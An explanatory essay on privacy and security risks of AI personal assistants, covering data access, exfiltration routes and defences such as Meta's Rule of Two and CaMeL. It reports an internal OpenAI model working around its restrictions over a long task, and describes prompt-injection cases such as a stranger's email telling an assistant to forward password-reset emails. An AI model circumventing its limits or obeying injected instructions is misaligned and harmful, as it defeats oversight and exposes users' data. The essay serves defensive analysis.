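Long tasks give an assistant more opportunities to combine steps. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that an internal model built to work alone for very long periods had worked around its restrictions during limited use inside the company. OpenAI's earlier tests had not revealed this behaviour, and the company paused access to the model. Checking single actions was no longer enough, because each step could look acceptable even though the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

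OpenAI then built a monitor that follows the whole task. If the model seems to be getting around a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the new model to remember them better.

OpenAI replayed a small set of past incidents with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It judged the missed actions to be of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. It gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate, and a model doesn't always misbehave in the same way when an incident is replayed. OpenAI's account is stronger evidence that checking actions one at a time can fail than that the new monitor works well.

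### Limits on totals

Some combinations are easier to catch because the steps are all the same kind. If a user limits each purchase to $50, an assistant can make eight purchases of $45 and spend $360 without breaking the rule. A limit of $100 a day would stop the third purchase. The assistant could still spend $3,000 in a 30-day month, so a user who can't afford that needs a monthly limit as well.

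A limit on total spending works only if the software using it stores earlier spending and adds it up, as Kodathala and colleagues found for budgets in Google's Agent Payments Protocol. The total also has to include spending across every card and shop the assistant can use, as well as payments that have started but not finished. If unfinished payments are left out, two purchases made at the same moment could each appear to fit within the remaining budget.

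The same approach works for actions that don't involve money. Suppose an assistant permanently deletes 1,200 messages, each with a 0.5% chance of being one the user needed. Each deletion looks safe, but the assistant will destroy six needed messages on average and is almost certain to destroy at least one. If the software stops for approval after 50 deletions, the expected number of mistakes by then is 0.25. The user can also review the batch at once instead of answering 50 separate questions. Designers could set similar limits on messages to new recipients or on files shared outside the household.

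A limit on totals would not stop the invoice email, which is a single message to an approved recipient and costs nothing. To catch it, the software has to check what is in the attachment and where it came from.

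## Whether access to personal data is a danger in itself

To catch the invoice email, software has to track everything the agent has read. A simpler precaution would be to let the assistant read less, but much of its usefulness comes from reading. An assistant that has seen the lease, the calendar and the bank balance can write the landlord a better reply and ask its user fewer questions first. Designers therefore tend to let it read widely and to check what it does afterwards. The case for doing so has three premises:

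1. Data an assistant has read harms nobody until someone uses it or passes it on.
2. Every use or transfer of the data is an action.
3. People or software can check actions before they take effect.

If all three are true, checking an assistant's actions is enough, and users can let it read almost anything. Several products fit this view. ChatGPT has a setting that lets it read everything without asking, and auto mode in Claude Code lets the assistant read files without review.

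Whether access to personal data is a danger in itself depends largely on whose actions count. A gate or an automated reviewer can check only what the assistant does through its tools. The provider, a thief or a court can also use the data, and those uses fall outside a definition of "action" limited to the assistant's tool use. A definition that covers anything anybody does would include them, but no reviewer could check all of those actions.

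OpenAI has treated access as a risk. When users of its 2025 ChatGPT agent took over the browser, the company did not collect what they typed. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* quotes OpenAI's reason: "it's safer if it never sees it".

### Reading gives the provider a copy

When an assistant opens a bank statement, the harness adds the text to the model's context. In most products the model runs on the provider's servers, so reading the statement sends the provider a copy. OpenClaw runs at home, but it also sends the provider a copy if its owner connects it to a commercial model.

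The provider may then keep the copy or learn from it. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, the company may train its models on information from connected apps if a personal user's "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. ChatGPT may also save relevant details to its memory. Privacy International notes that the training setting is on by default and argues that training should be opt-in for everyone. It is already opt-in for business customers.

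Stored data can also leak. *Artificial Insecurity*, a report by the European digital rights network EDRi, describes how an attacker obtained OpenAI users' names, email addresses and locations through an outside analytics company. OpenAI says the attacker got no chats, so the case mainly shows that user data spreads to companies users have never heard of. The report also cites the security firm Koi, which found that browser extensions with eight million users were collecting people's prompts and the AI's answers, even though many of the extensions were marketed as offering "AI protection".

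A court can make a provider keep data it had promised to delete. In May 2025 a US judge hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs, including chats that users had deleted. The order lasted until September. Privacy International expects governments to seek access to AI companies' data collections, which it calls "tempting datastores".

An AI company may be the only firm with all of a user's personal data, even though Google already has the email and the bank already has the transactions. A pharmacy payment, an email from a clinic and three blocked-out afternoons in a calendar reveal much more together than apart. Privacy International shares this concern and warns that assistants will generate new datasets about people.

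It is harder to say whether reading someone's personal data harms them if nothing further happens. Most people would object to a neighbour who read their diary and told nobody. Yet spam filters have scanned email for decades, and few people feel wronged. An assistant with a memory falls between the two because it keeps notes on what its user's messages mean.

### People who never agreed

Other people wrote nearly everything in a user's inbox, so Privacy International asks what happens to "your family's data, or your employer's data" as well as the user's own. OpenAI's help page *Finances in ChatGPT* suggests telling ChatGPT things like "My rent is split with my partner" and how much the user still owes their parents, though the partner and parents have no say in whether this information is shared.

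People have always risked having their messages seen by someone other than the recipient, since anyone can forward an email and executives have long had secretaries who open their post. Connecting a mailbox to an assistant exposes far more than forwarding an email, because it hands over years of messages from hundreds of people at once instead of one chosen message. Those people get little protection from refusing to use an assistant themselves. If a person writes to 100 others and each has a 5% chance of having connected an assistant, the chance that at least one has is over 99%.

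Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, has made the best-known version of this objection. Signal uses end-to-end encryption, so only the devices of the people in a conversation can read it. The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’* summarises her central argument that an agent able to read messages before the phone encrypts them, or after it decrypts them, makes the encryption irrelevant to privacy.

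Whittaker also expects attackers to exploit this access. Bloomberg's *AI agents ‘perilous’ for secure apps such as Signal, Whittaker says* (2026) reports Whittaker's argument that a useful agent needs access to apps that store data such as card details and contacts. "If you give a system like that root access permissions, it can be hijacked," Whittaker said. Root access is complete control of a device. A few months earlier, Whittaker had called agents an existential threat to secure messaging, as Nolan reported in *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging* (2025).

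The objection about encryption applies even if nobody attacks the agent. If one person in a group chat has an agent that reads the screen, the agent's provider may receive messages that everyone else believed were private. The danger of hijacking is less certain because it depends on how well the agent's defences work. Both objections are strongest against agents built into an operating system. An assistant connected only to a Gmail account can't read Signal, but users don't always know what they have connected, as Jason Aten's dispute with Meta over his text messages shows.

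### Ways to keep data from the provider

One answer is for the provider not to keep the data. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI offers new privacy protection in Zero Data Retention for its AI* (2026) describes a service that OpenAI announced in August for eligible API customers. OpenAI doesn't retain their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request, and its staff can't review them. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which the law requires OpenAI to report.

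Keeping no customer data would normally make it harder for a provider to detect misuse that develops over many requests. According to Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models*, OpenAI's automated checks can still look for patterns across related requests. The content stays on the customer's systems or is encrypted with keys the customer controls, and OpenAI receives only limited safety signals.

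This kind of promise has held up under legal pressure. The 2025 court order didn't affect customers with zero data retention, since OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. But those customers are companies that build on OpenAI's models, and people who use ChatGPT don't get the same terms. A personal assistant also has to store some data to work well. A Dot that watches for price drops needs a record of what its user bought. Even checking an assistant's actions creates private records, because a complete log of those actions also shows what its user has been doing.

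Isolating an assistant limits what it can reach, but does not protect data the user has deliberately given it, such as the inbox it is supposed to sort. Muse and Dots each run on a separate cloud computer, which keeps them away from the files on the user's own machine, but the provider runs that computer. OpenClaw users can choose to run its tools in containers, which are sealed-off environments that restrict a program's access. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* quotes the statement in OpenClaw's own documentation that this is "not a perfect security boundary".

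Ordinary encryption can't hide an email from the model, because the model has to work on readable text, but the provider can run the model on sealed hardware that its own staff can't look into. Apple announced a system like this, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. An iPhone sends data only to servers running software that Apple has published for outside inspection, and the servers delete the data after answering. Users still have to trust the hardware, and researchers with physical access to similar commercial chips have broken their protections. Sealed hardware also can't stop an assistant from emailing a tax return to the wrong person.

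Sometimes an assistant can act without reading the sensitive data. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says agents can pay through the wallet without access to the user's actual card details. The payment network supplies a substitute number. This works because an assistant can use a card number without understanding it, but it wouldn't work for a task like answering a landlord, where the assistant needs to understand the lease.

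### Data can leave through steps that look like reading

The second premise has a more technical problem. Even to read a web page, an assistant has to send the site the page's address, and an address can contain other text. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log the addresses people request. If hidden instructions get an assistant to open an address with its user's bank balance in it, the site's owner can read the balance in the log. This is why Waghmare and Sufi's rule counted page visits as a possible way for data to leave.

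Data can leave this way without any attacker. OpenAI says ChatGPT can use information from connected apps to inform its web searches. If a user asks for exercises for a sore back and the assistant has read a letter from their surgeon, a search for "exercises after spinal fusion" would find better advice but also reveal the operation to the search company. Apps can receive data too. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the design app Canva for a flyer, and Canva may use what ChatGPT remembers about the user's dog-walking business. The app's privacy policy then applies to that information.

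Even an action that seems very safe, such as sending a message to the assistant's own user, can expose data. In May 2026, Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its user without approval. Those emails could include images hosted elsewhere, so an attacker could receive data when the user opened the message.

A message can also disclose too much even if the user approved it. Suppose the landlord asks for a decision on the lease, and the assistant drafts a reply that accepts but asks for a later start date because the user has just lost their job. The user sees that the recipient and the answer are right, and approves it. The approval confirmed that the user wanted to send a reply, but the landlord now knows about the job loss.

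A defender of the argument can respond by counting every outgoing request as an action. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a similar approach, a check called Safe Url that is meant to detect when information from a conversation is about to reach a third party. The check either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way.

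Anthropic had a fixed rule that Claude's web tool could open only addresses that came from the user or a search. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened, and Ayush Paul used this gap to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed the gap. Counting requests as actions is an improvement, but it protects users only if the designer has thought of every way data could leave the system.

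OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a setting that blocks in advance most of the ways data could be sent to an attacker, but also disables some useful features. OpenAI made it available to personal accounts in June 2026. With it on, ChatGPT can't browse live pages or retrieve images, a trade-off that The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* calls significant. OpenAI warns that some risk remains, for instance through connected apps, and hidden instructions can still distort an answer. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, recommends the mode only for people at elevated risk. Willison likes it because it relies on fixed rules instead of an AI's judgement, but he infers from its existence that ChatGPT's normal settings don't offer robust protection against a determined attacker.

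### A leak can't be undone

Checking every transfer will still let some unwanted ones through, as the experiments with testers and automated reviewers showed. A disclosure is permanent, though its consequences vary. People can change a leaked password within a minute and replace a passport in a few weeks, but they can't change or replace a diagnosis.

A given catch rate is also less useful against attackers than it seems. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) is suspicious of security products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade". If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who sends 14 emails has a better-than-even chance that at least one succeeds. After 100 emails, the chance is over 99%. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that stops one email will probably stop a near copy,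 but an attacker can vary the wording. A reviewer that catches 95% of an assistant's honest mistakes is still very useful, because nobody is changing those mistakes to get past it.

Tests with adaptive attackers support Willison's suspicion. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adapting their methods to each one. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had usually reported attack success rates near zero. Newer models resist injections much better, and no attack succeeded in a test of auto mode that Anthropic commissioned, but Rehberger later got past auto mode. When a leak would be serious and permanent, keeping the assistant from reading the data is safer than relying on a check of what it sends out.

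### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison thinks the danger comes from a combination of three things, which he calls the lethal trifecta:

- access to private data
- exposure to content an attacker could have written
- a way to send data out

An email assistant has all three. In Willison's example, a stranger emails the assistant, claiming that its user wants his password-reset emails forwarded to another address and then deleted from the inbox. If the assistant obeys, the attacker can take over the user's other accounts.

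Willison lists 17 products in which this kind of leak was possible, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. The list counts flaws that researchers reported, not thefts. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But a company can't block every route when users connect tools from different makers, as the Model Context Protocol encourages them to do. Willison advises those users to avoid the combination altogether.

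Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should be able to do no more than two of three things in one session: process untrustworthy input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three should have supervision by a person or by "another reliable means of validation". Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes deleting files and making purchases as well as sending data.

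Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical Email-Bot that an attacker tries to hijack with a spam message. Removing any one property stops the attack, but the drawbacks for the user differ greatly depending on which one is removed.

| What the designer removes | How Email-Bot then works | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It processes email only from trusted senders, such as close friends | Help with mail from anyone new |
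| Private data | It runs in a test environment without the real inbox | Nearly all of its value |
| Free communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Unattended replies to new people |

Only the last option is practical for a personal assistant, because an inbox contains both private data and messages from strangers. An assistant that reads it therefore already has two of the three properties. If reading email rules out free sending, granting permission to read is a significant decision.

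Meta also allows an agent to change its properties partway through a session. For example, it could research hotels on the open web without access to private data, then lose its outside connection before it opens the user's calendar. It could then suggest dates that fit, but a person would have to approve the booking.

The rule has limits, some of which Meta points out itself. It doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or what the provider does with the data, and a user may confirm a warning blindly. Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that Meta's diagram labelled untrustworthy input combined with the power to change things as "safe". An agent with no private data can still do damage if a hostile web page takes control of it. Meta accepted the criticism, changed the diagram and now describes the rule as a minimum.

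Muse, which Meta launched 11 months later, has all three properties, so under Meta's rule it needs reliable supervision. Meta has published no catch rate for Sentinel, so outsiders can't tell whether Sentinel is reliable enough.

### A read-only assistant for bank accounts

ChatGPT's finance feature is a good test of whether access alone is a danger, because it can take almost no actions. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 15 May as a preview for US subscribers to the expensive Pro plan. Users link their accounts through Plaid, a company that connects apps to banks. ChatGPT can then see balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it can't see full account numbers or change anything. OpenAI added credit reports in September, and the feature began reaching free accounts in October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. OpenAI's current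 help page still says that it can't move money, pay bills or make trades.

The argument for checking only actions is most convincing here, because no hidden instruction can make this feature send money to a thief. Reading the data also has a clear benefit. In OpenAI's launch post, ChatGPT suggests things like eating out less often to someone who wants to save more, but when it has their bank data, it names the categories where the money went and proposes a limit for each.

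The second answer also shows how an assistant can do harm without taking any action. It lists about $1,620 of spending on dining and drinks from 1 February to 9 May, or roughly $500 a month. It then proposes a cap of $450 a month and estimates a saving of $150 to $250, but the cap would save about $50. The other large categories have similar errors. By the figures in the example, the whole plan would save around $240 to $350 a month, not the $705 given in the answer. ChatGPT advises the user to transfer $500 to savings automatically every month, which could leave them short of money.

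One example on a marketing page doesn't show how often the feature miscalculates. OpenAI scored the default model at 79 out of 100 on its own finance benchmark. But an approval gate doesn't check advice, which reaches the user as an ordinary answer, and the bank data makes that advice more persuasive than a generic tip. The user makes the transfer, so the assistant uses the data without taking any action itself.

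"Read-only" also describes only the connection to the bank, not the whole assistant. ChatGPT can search the web, and separate plugins let it propose asset trades, which the user must confirm one at a time with the financial company. Under the Rule of Two, the finance feature is acceptable only if nothing else in the same session gives an attacker a way to get data out. Bank records can also contain untrustworthy input, because the person who makes a payment often writes the reference that appears on the statement.

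The remaining risk is that a year of transactions can reveal that someone sees a therapist, pays union dues, donates to a mosque or sends money to an ex-partner. OpenAI says that disconnecting an account deletes the synced data from its systems within 30 days, but that information in past chats and financial memories remains until the user deletes it separately. When the feature launched, American Banker asked OpenAI how it was storing and securing the data, but had received no reply when it published *OpenAI launches Plaid integration for ChatGPT Pro users*.

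Many people may reasonably accept this risk, especially if they are struggling to keep track of their debts. But the risk comes from the access itself, so an approval button couldn't reduce it.

### Which flows of information are appropriate

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that privacy means information flowing according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared, rather than secrecy or control over one's data. People share sensitive information all the time, and they object when its flow breaks those norms. To judge a flow, Nissenbaum asks who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind it is, and on what terms it is shared, such as in confidence or in exchange for a service.

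Suppose an assistant reads a letter from a cancer clinic and then tells the user's employer about the absence. "I'll be away on Tuesday afternoon" fits the norms of a workplace, while "I have an oncology appointment on Tuesday" may not. Both messages involve the same letter, tool and recipient, so a rule about reading or sending email can't distinguish them. A reviewer would have to check whether the content is appropriate for the recipient. Muse's messages with Matt Robb's home address failed that test, because someone who has only made an offer doesn't need the address until they agree a pickup.

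This theory partly supports the argument, since it locates the problem in how information flows. But information also flows when the assistant reads. When it opens the letter, the AI company receives it, and the clinic and the patient may not have had that company in mind. A secretary who reads a friend's private message is expected to keep it secret, but it is less clear what the friend can expect of a company whose settings may allow it to train on the message.

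Nissenbaum's approach gives less guidance where norms are still forming, as they are for AI assistants. If people get used to AI companies reading their mail, the norm could shift without anyone deciding that it should. Nissenbaum therefore asks whether a new practice serves the purposes of the setting. For example, patients need to be frank with their doctors, so a practice that makes them hold back is bad even if it has become normal.

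Language models can recognise such norms without following them. In *PrivacyLens* (2024), Shao, Li and colleagues gave models everyday tasks that involved sensitive information. GPT-4 leaked some of it in 26% of cases and Llama 3 in 39%, even when told to protect privacy. The models did much better when the researchers asked them whether a disclosure was acceptable. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra probably leak less, although OpenAI's tests use simulated office tasks that differ too much from those in *PrivacyLens* for a direct comparison.

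A designer can apply the same idea before the assistant talks to anyone. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024) splits the work between two models. The first receives the user's data and the task, but nothing written by outsiders, and selects only the details the task needs. The second receives those details and talks to the outside party. A hostile request cut the share of private data that a single model protected from 94% to 45%. The split design protected 97%, because the model talking to the outside party never received the rest of the data. Its weakness is that someone has to know in advance what the task needs, which is difficult for a request like "sort out my inbox".

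### Designs that track where data may go

CaMeL lets an assistant work with private data but controls where each piece can go. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google and ETH Zurich describe the design in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison considered the paper an exception to the "alarmingly little progress" he had seen on prompt injection in two and a half years.

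Suppose a user writes, "Send my lease to the accountant Anna recommended in her last email." CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds Anna's last email, extracts the accountant's address, finds the lease and sends it.
2. A second model reads Anna's email and extracts the address. It has no tools, so hidden instructions in the email can't make it do anything else.
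3. The software that runs the program labels each value with its source and with who may see it. The address came from Anna's email, and only the user and the landlord may see the lease.
4. Before sending, the software checks these labels against a set of rules. The accountant isn't on the list for the lease, so it asks the user.

The strict separation prevents a hostile email from adding a step to the plan. The email could still supply a false address, so the labels are also necessary. Both protections are ordinary code, so an attacker can't disable them with persuasive text.

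The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel. It completed 77% of tasks with a guarantee that its rules held, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. It also used nearly three times as much text per task, which makes it slower and more expensive. These results come from 2025 models, and stronger models may lose fewer tasks. For most users, keeping attackers from sending their data away would be worth losing seven tasks in 100.

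The larger drawback is that someone has to decide who may receive a lease, a photo or a medical letter. When Yan's participants had to make such choices, they mostly chose "ask". Rules that are too strict cause approval fatigue, a problem the CaMeL paper acknowledges.

The design can't handle some requests. If a user says "do whatever my boss asks for in this email", the planning model can't write the program without seeing the email, which it must not see. A hostile message can still corrupt a summary, because the text passes through the second model. Willison adds that designs like this are for developers and can't protect people who assemble an assistant from separate tools.

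CaMeL also controls only the data that leaves through the assistant's tools. The second model still has to read Anna's email, so if it runs on a provider's servers, the provider has a copy before any of the rules apply.
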